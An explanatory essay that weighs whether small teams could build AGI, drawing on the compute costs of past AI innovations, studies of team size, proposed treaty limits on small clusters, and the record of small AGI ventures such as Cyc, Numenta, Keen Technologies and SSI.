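In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a yearly image-recognition contest. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

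Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). His computer had two Nvidia gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so the team put half of it on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

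Krizhevsky and colleagues also made training faster with a simpler function. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes the sum, x, through a function. The usual functions flatten out when x is large, so small changes to the parameters hardly affect the output and learning slows down. They used max(0, x), which keeps rising. A small test network with this function reached the same error rate six times faster than one with a usual function.

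Each AlexNet training run took five or six days. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the settings and retraining, which allowed time for at most about 70 full runs. Nvidia rated each of his two graphics cards at about 1.6 trillion FLOP per second. Even if both had run at full speed all year, one H100 could now do the same work, including the failed runs, in three days for about $200.

AlexNet was so cheap partly because other people had already paid for the expensive parts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students had spent about three years building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with paid online workers. Nvidia had made its graphics chips programmable for uses other than graphics. A similar network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland had won four contests on smaller datasets in 2011, but it didn't change the field.

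Krizhevsky and his two colleagues correctly expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve their results. Google later bought the company the three had formed.

### The transformer

Five years later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The team wanted to improve translation between languages, and trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Most of the best translation programs at the time were LSTMs or similar networks, in which information from the first token had to pass through many steps to reach the last.

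A transformer lets every token draw on every other token directly. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key to get a set of scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Without the division by √d, queries and keys of 64 numbers each would typically produce scores about 8 above or below zero, and a token whose score is 8 higher than another's gets about 3,000 times the weight. The team suspected that such extreme weights would nearly stop the model from learning.

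The larger of the two main models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained in three and a half days. It beat the best previous English-to-German translation system by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom did the work at Google. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the basic idea, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez helped replace the team's software, which greatly improved the results. The team also relied on earlier inventions, including residual connections, which let information skip layers, and Adam, a procedure for adjusting parameters.

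"Attention Is All You Need" introduced a model that could translate sentences but wasn't a general assistant. Turning its design into one took far more training compute. GPT-3 needed about 13,000 times as much as the larger of the paper's two translation models, and GPT-4 about 900,000 times as much.

### What 36 innovations cost

AlexNet and the transformer could be unusual cases. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a more systematic record by tracing the innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. This Barnett is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, not the Matthew Barnett who helped produce the 10³⁵ FLOP estimate.

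The table lists AlexNet and nine of the innovations Barnett found. It gives the hardware's peak speed as a multiple of one H100's, and the cost of the reported experiments at $2.95 per H100-hour.

| Advance | Authors | Where they worked | Hardware (H100s) | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | University of Toronto | 0.003 | $200 at most, for a year |
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into fragments), 2015 | 3 | British university | 0.02 | $18 |
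| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | Google | 0.09 | $82 |
| AdamW (adjusts parameters), 2017 | 2 | German university | 0.3 | $36 |
| RMSNorm (keeps internal numbers stable), 2019 | 2 | British university | 0.15 | $280 |
| ZeRO (divides training between chips), 2019 | 4 | Microsoft | 51 | Negligible |
| SwiGLU (a better function inside each layer), 2020 | 1 | Google | 1.5 | $1,100 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order), 2021 | 6 | Chinese company | 1 | $200 |
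| Chinchilla (balances model size and text), 2022 | 22 | DeepMind | Not given | $215,000 |
| FlashAttention (reduces waiting for memory), 2022 | 5 | American universities | 2.6 | $1,300 |

Other landmarks of the period also had short author lists. Adam had two authors, denoising diffusion (a way to generate images) had three, and residual networks and GPT-1 had four each. Latent diffusion, which reduced the compute needed to generate images, had five, and generative adversarial networks, an earlier image-generation method, had eight.

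Barnett found 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors had used in the main stage of training. For each one, Barnett estimated the compute used by every model trained for the original paper and added up the results. Barnett recorded the speed of the hardware separately, because some innovations need many chips but hardly any computation. For example, a new way of dividing a model between chips may give mathematically identical results to the old way, so a few training steps on a large cluster are enough to test it. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation.

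About half of the innovations fit within the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (around 10²¹ FLOP), and about half fit on eight H100s. Only ten clearly meet both limits.

The hardware result is less certain than the compute result. Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 of the innovations, and 13 of those used less than eight H100s' worth. Most of the others used a lot of compute, and nine took more than 6×10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s over seven months. If all of the others needed more than eight H100s, the share of innovations that used less would fall to 36%.

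The experiments look more accessible to small builders when measured in money. An individual with $10,000 could pay for the reported experiments behind any one of 23 of the 36 innovations, if someone would rent out a large cluster for a few hours. A small group with $1 million could pay for those behind any one of the 36. Repeating the experiments for all 36 would cost about $3 million, less than half the cost of renting the hardware for DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

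### Rising costs and missing failures

Of the 22 innovations from before 2023, 15 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 3 of the 14 from 2023 and 2024. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, Barnett estimates that the compute used for an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year, but chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers must have been spending more.

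If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Renting that much compute now costs about $2 million, twice a small group's budget. But the trends are based on the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since a lab with thousands of chips has little reason to use less. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for different kinds of innovation.

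The catalogue also leaves out some large uses of compute. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the totals exclude failed attempts and Parmar's unpublished variants of the transformer. They also exclude the earlier research that each innovation built on and later tests of whether it helped large models, which matter because some gains appear only at scale. Secret innovations at companies like OpenAI and Google are missing too, and they may have required much more or much less compute.

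The cost of failed attempts could by itself change the conclusion for an individual. The median innovation took about 10²¹ FLOP, which costs roughly $2,000 at current rental prices. If testing any idea costs this much and one idea in fifty works, each success costs about $100,000 on average. A small group with $1 million could then expect about ten successes. An individual could test only five ideas and would have about a 10% chance of finding one that works.

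A thousand such individuals would still make about 100 discoveries between them. So some outsider could be quite likely to find a useful method even if each one will probably fail. But nobody knows the real success rate, and it is probably far lower for a discovery as large as the one Byrnes expects than for a better way to encode word order.

### Small teams with large employers

Barnett classified 29 of the 36 innovations as coming from industry and 7 as academic. None came from an independent researcher. That is still a poor record for people working alone, even though it partly reflects how Barnett built the catalogue, because companies tend to cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek had itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3.

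An employer provides much more than the chips listed in a paper. The transformer team had salaries, colleagues with different skills and a company that could use the result. Universities can also supply a lot of hardware. One academic paper in the catalogue, on splitting long texts between chips, used the equivalent of about 400 H100s. A hobbyist who rents the same eight chips as a Google team therefore doesn't have the same chance of success.

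GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was the best-known independent project of the period. Two members of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, released it in 2021 after training it on chips lent by Google. It gave outsiders a capable open model, but it wasn't a landmark technical advance, because it followed the basic design OpenAI had already used for GPT-3.

Most of these teams also discovered only one component of a larger system. DeepSeek-V3 needed an efficient attention method, a stable way to adjust its parameters, good data and a way to divide the work between thousands of chips. No single team invented all of these. The record is therefore good evidence that a small team can find an important part of an AGI, but much weaker evidence that it could build the whole system. Ventures that set out to build AGI are a more direct test of whether a small team could do so.

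Byrnes could reply that his method, a simple learning algorithm that runs on a few chips, wouldn't need ZeRO or most other techniques for large clusters. But AlexNet, which also ran on very little hardware, still needed ImageNet, Nvidia's software and decades of earlier research on neural networks.

### Are small teams better at discovery?

Some research suggests that small teams have an advantage over large ones in disrupting science and technology. Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). They published a larger version in *Nature* in 2019 as *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*.

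They scored each paper by how later papers cited it. If later authors cite a paper but not the work it built on, the paper has probably replaced that work:

disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means the paper has completely displaced the work it cites, and −1 means later papers always cite it together with that work.

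Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained when they compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for differences in subject. Computing and engineering were consistent exceptions. The data covered only journals, and researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, as the AlexNet and transformer teams did.

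The result may also come from a flaw in the score. Huang and Xie (2026) point out in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that larger teams cite more references, which automatically lowers their scores. Suppose each later paper that cites a given paper has a 5% chance of also citing each of its references. Then 60% of the later papers will cite none of the references if there are 10, but only 13% will if there are 40. If we ignore R, the score falls from 0.20 to −0.74, even though the paper's ideas are no less original.

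When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references so that papers from teams of every size had similar numbers of them, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They then designed a score that considers one reference at a time. It was much better at identifying prizewinning papers, and its average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They don't claim that adding people causes better discoveries, since larger teams may have more money or choose different topics.

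Neither study is very informative about small builders. By these standards the transformer's eight authors were a large team, and a company of 30 would be enormous. A small builder mainly lacks money and compute, which author counts don't measure. Both studies also cover only published work, so they leave out failures that were never published. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that "if you want to do discovery, you have to gamble" and that most efforts fail.

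### Limits on small clusters

Barnett's group at MIRI wants very low limits on computing clusters, partly because researchers might make discoveries with little compute. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

They chose a limit of 16 chips as a compromise. Under their optimistic assumptions about efficiency, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where their monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where their ban begins. Hardly any individuals own that much hardware, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think inspectors could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and probably one of 10,000, but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. They would still consider lowering the limit to eight.

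The limit also covers memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, enough to run a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 but not of Kimi K3.

A limit of 16 would do little to stop the kind of research in Barnett's catalogue, since 15 of the 23 innovations with known hardware would have been possible within it. Lowering the limit to eight would have excluded only two more. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban some AI research, though they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban could cover work like AdamW and RMSNorm, each developed by a two-person university team.

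A research ban would be hard to enforce against people with so little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls clusters of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and considers other ways to enforce a ban, such as rewarding whistleblowers and interviewing researchers. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, mostly because people and companies tend to obey the law. Scher expects rogue academics and other researchers with few resources to make progress slowly or through a new kind of AI, if at all.

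Any fixed limit would also become less effective as algorithms improved. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Sixteen H100s have about the same peak speed as 75 RTX 5090s. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in about four years one RTX 5090 will be able to do what now takes 16 H100s, provided the model fits in its memory. At sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, that point would come in about a year. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and wants governments to act early, since nobody knows when it will be too late.

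The training run Byrnes expects would fall below these limits. It would need only ten H100s, fewer than the proposed limit on cluster size, and half the compute at which monitoring would begin. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty wouldn't be robust to a new kind of AI that needs far less compute. The treaty would have to rely on its research ban to stop a small team with the right idea.

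## Small independent ventures that aimed directly at general AI

Some small groups have tried to build a complete general intelligence on their own. As far as anyone knows, none has succeeded. The implications for future attempts depend on what these groups lacked.

### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, has twice tried to list every project working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), which used a wider search, lists 72 in 37 countries.

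The survey drew on searches of the web, academic databases, the proceedings of AGI conferences, a directory of start-ups and the code-sharing site GitHub. It counted a project as active if the project had published any update in the previous three years, even one that showed no progress. It left out deep-learning groups that didn't explicitly aim at AGI, because there were too many to cover. It defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, so some of the projects were aiming at less than the full range of human intellectual work.

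| Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Over 50 | 4 |

By headcount, 66 of the 72 projects were no bigger than a small company, though some of these were part of universities or large firms such as Baidu and Uber. If each project is counted at the midpoint of its size range, the 68 projects with 50 people or fewer employed about 700 people in total, far fewer than OpenAI alone employs now.

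Only 18 of the projects had a dedicated effort on AGI safety. Another 12 acknowledged the issue, four dismissed it, and Fitzgerald and colleagues couldn't find a position for the other 38. This is weak evidence that small builders would be careless, because three people with no working system may see little reason to publish a safety policy. A more concrete concern is that 33 projects had put at least some of their code online. If one of those had found a method that worked, strangers might have been able to copy it immediately.

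Fitzgerald and colleagues also found that at least 70 projects were active in 2017 and that 57 of them were still active in 2020. Most of the others stopped quietly. Microsoft bought one of them, Maluuba. The leaders of another retired. Claes Strannegård left a project called Alice in Wonderland for Animats, another project in the survey, and Itamar Arel of DeSTIN went to work for companies. Hardly any of these projects ended with a decisive experiment showing that the method couldn't work, so the end of a project doesn't by itself show that its ideas were wrong.

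### Five older ventures

Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984. He thought computers lacked common sense because they hadn't been given obvious facts, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. His staff wrote these facts by hand as rules in formal logic, and a program drew conclusions from them. In 1986 Lenat guessed that the job would take about 350 person-years. His company, Cycorp, put in well over 1,000 and wrote millions of rules, but Cyc never became able to learn the rest by reading. Cycorp sold the system to businesses and to US defence agencies, which used it for work such as analysing terrorism.

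Numenta, which Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005 after founding Palm Computing, tried to imitate the cortex using many copies of one learning unit, each predicting its next input. The method was useful for spotting unusual patterns in data streams, but it never rivalled deep learning on standard tests. By 2023 Numenta was selling software that made other people's language models run faster. In 2024 it started an open-source project to continue its brain research.

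Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left and co-founded Vicarious in 2010. It raised well over $100 million and was among the six largest projects in the 2020 survey. Its best-known program learned to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots, from far fewer examples than rival programs needed. Vicarious then turned to controlling robot arms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022 for about $100 million, less than investors had put in.

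Ben Goertzel's OpenCog runs logical reasoning, neural networks and an automatic search for useful programs on one shared store of knowledge, in the hope that each will make up for the others' weaknesses. Goertzel also leads SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that uses OpenCog's technology and raised $36 million from a cryptocurrency sale in 2017. A redesigned version of OpenCog, called OpenCog Hyperon, reached an early test release in 2024.

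GoodAI began in Prague in 2014 with $10 million that Marek Rosa had made from computer games. Its researchers wanted an agent that would learn skills gradually, each building on the last. A decade later the company was making game characters that ran on large language models.

All five ventures produced something useful or publishable, but none produced a system with anything like general ability. Compute was clearly not the main obstacle for Cyc, since faster chips wouldn't have written its rules. It is harder to tell whether compute was the main obstacle for the others. Numenta and GoodAI both ended up working with language models, which much larger organisations had developed.

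### Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

John Carmack, a programmer of the game *Doom*, founded Keen Technologies in 2022. According to Amii, a Canadian AI institute, its first funding round raised $20 million, the upper limit of a small company's budget. Carmack then teamed up with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They aimed to have a "genuine AI prototype by 2030" and to document any "signs of life" of AGI along the way.

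Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk in which Carmack described the work. His slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, list six researchers. In them he also admits to some missteps, such as working at too low a level and avoiding larger experiments for too long. Carmack had decided against language models, which he thinks "can know everything without learning anything". He wanted an agent that learns from its own experience, and he chose to start with old Atari games.

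In most experiments of this kind, the simulated game pauses while the program chooses its next move. Carmack objected that the real world doesn't pause, so his team built a robot to play on a real console. A camera watched the screen, a gaming laptop chose the action, and three small motors moved the joystick. The agent learned reasonably well within a few hours. Some of the best agents from simulated games did badly once the researchers added a realistic delay between choosing an action and seeing its effect.

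Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) published a finished version in *Physical Atari*. It costs under $1,000 to build and ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. They also found that small differences between training and use could make an agent much worse, and they take this as a reason for robots to keep learning while they work.

Carmack also proposed a new test in which an agent would play perhaps eight games in sequence, for 400,000 frames each, and go through the set three times. This would take about 44 hours at 60 frames a second. Only the last round would count, so an agent would do badly if learning each new game made it forget the earlier ones. Carmack also wanted agents to begin a new game with more skill than a beginner, and pointed out that one well-known system learned a new game better from scratch than after training on others. Three years in, the venture was still trying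 to get a program to benefit from playing one video game when it started another.

In July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed, two of the six researchers, left to start Oak Lab. Sutton thinks current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab hopes to one day build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

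How much computation would 20 watts provide? An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at the same efficiency

20 ÷ 700 × 4×10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1×10¹³ FLOP per second

This is at the bottom of the range that Carlsmith got from counting signals in the brain, and almost 90 times lower than his central estimate. Oak Lab would therefore need much more efficient chips, unless the brain does less useful computation than Carlsmith thinks likely. If Oak Lab succeeded, almost anyone could afford to run the resulting system. That makes it one of the real ventures closest to the sudden, cheap breakthrough that Byrnes predicts, but it has not yet achieved its aim.

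### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when few serious researchers would admit to that goal. It made its name with a program, published in 2013, that learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Google bought the company the next year.

OpenAI started in December 2015 with around ten researchers and substantial funding. Its backers pledged $1 billion, of which it received about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to Robotics and Automation News, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Nvidia in September 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of computing systems, and Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion. Ten gigawatts would power 500 million of Oak Lab's 20-watt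 agents.

These two groups mattered a great deal despite starting small, but both needed a rich partner to pay for the computing required to reach the frontier of language models.

Their growth also makes the record of small ventures look worse than it should. A small group that gets an impressive result tends to attract investors or a buyer and grow, so the groups that remain small are disproportionately those that haven't impressed anyone. This is somewhat reassuring for safety, because a promising group would usually become large and visible before it reached AGI. That reassurance doesn't apply to a group that hides its results or doesn't need more money.

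### Few people, a lot of money

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is sometimes given as an example of what a small team can do. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The Chinese technology site 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) counted 33 people on SSI's LinkedIn page, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its staff at over 50. But SSI had raised $1 billion within three months of starting, and $7 billion by July 2026.

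Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has started a company called Discovery Loop that also has few staff and a lot of funding. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* cites a Financial Times report that it has raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people. The company's stated aim is to speed up science, not to build AGI.

The last column of the table shows how much computation each venture could buy if it used all the money it had raised to rent H100s at $2.95 an hour.

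| Venture | Staff | Money raised | Money per person | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest small company | 30 | $20 million | $670,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Keen Technologies | 6 researchers | $20 million (first round) | $3.3 million | 10²⁵ |
| Discovery Loop | 43 | $1.2 billion | $28 million | 6×10²⁶ |
| SSI | Over 50 | $7 billion | Up to $140 million | 3.4×10²⁷ |

SSI's money would pay for almost seven times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If SSI builds AGI, it will have shown that 50 exceptional people can do it with several billion dollars, but that would be very little evidence that 50 people could do it with $20 million. It would still matter to regulators, because SSI would easily fall under a rule based on chips but not under one that applied only to companies with many employees.

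In July 2026 Nvidia announced that it would invest in SSI and give it access to Nvidia's newest systems, which would increase SSI's compute tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI said its research was now "worth scaling", according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Levy added that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked [extremely skilled] team operates a big computer". This fits Greenblatt's expectation that a new method will first work at large scale. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in encouraging that view, since SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

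SSI keeps its research secret and, when the Nvidia deal was announced, had no product or revenue. In August, Globes reported a rumour that its first model can update its own parameters while reading a document, instead of just holding the text in its context window. If so, the model might need fewer chips, and large labs would lose some of the advantage of scale. The evidence is thin, and includes the opinions of unnamed experts and a researcher's post about trying a model from an anonymous company.

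### How would anyone know?

In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo start-up led by a former Google researcher, announced what it called the first AGI-capable model. Its three criteria were that the system had to learn new skills without existing data or human help, do so safely and reliably, and use no more energy than a person would to learn the same skill. The company chose these criteria itself, and a robot that taught itself a few tasks could meet them without being able to do most intellectual work.

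Large companies aren't much more careful with the term "AGI". In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking about GPT-6 Astra, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize had already warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

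These announcements were premature, since even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. A claim from an unknown start-up would need much better support than a list of its own criteria. AGI Society mentions a test from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage that would be harder to game, in which a system must succeed at eight of ten very different tasks. The test would be better still if outsiders ran it on problems the company had never seen.

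### How much do the failures predict?

Suppose each of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey had the same independent chance p of eventually building AGI. The chance that all of them would fail is

(1 − p)⁷²

If each project had a 4% chance of success, all 72 would fail only about 5% of the time, so their record is decent evidence against chances that high. But if the chance were 0.1%, all 72 would fail 93% of the time. The lack of any success among 72 projects is therefore compatible with a serious risk from ten thousand builders. The 72 also include the four large projects, and some of the others haven't finished trying, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

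The larger problem is that p may have changed. If the price of compute has fallen 1.4-fold a year since Numenta started, a dollar now buys over a thousand times as much. If those ventures failed because they had too little compute, we can infer little from their failure about what the same people could do today. Someone who judged neural networks by their record in 2005 could have made the same mistake and concluded that they would never recognise photographs well.

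However, the frontier labs have far more compute than small builders, which weakens the compute explanation as a reason to expect small builders to succeed. If the missing ingredient is an idea instead, the past failures are some evidence that small teams will struggle to find it, because Hawkins, Goertzel, Carmack and others were looking for it and didn't find it. That evidence is limited, since only a few hundred people were looking, and many of them were testing very different ideas.

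Secret projects wouldn't appear in any of this evidence. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had existed in 2017 but only became public later, and guessed that about six more were hidden in 2020. That method can only find projects that eventually go public, so it would miss a hobbyist who worked alone for five years and gave up, or one who is still working in secret.

No small group has visibly produced AGI. This is good evidence that none has built it and used it on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that none is close, because a team using the kind of method Byrnes expects might have little more to show before it succeeded than a robot that plays Atari.
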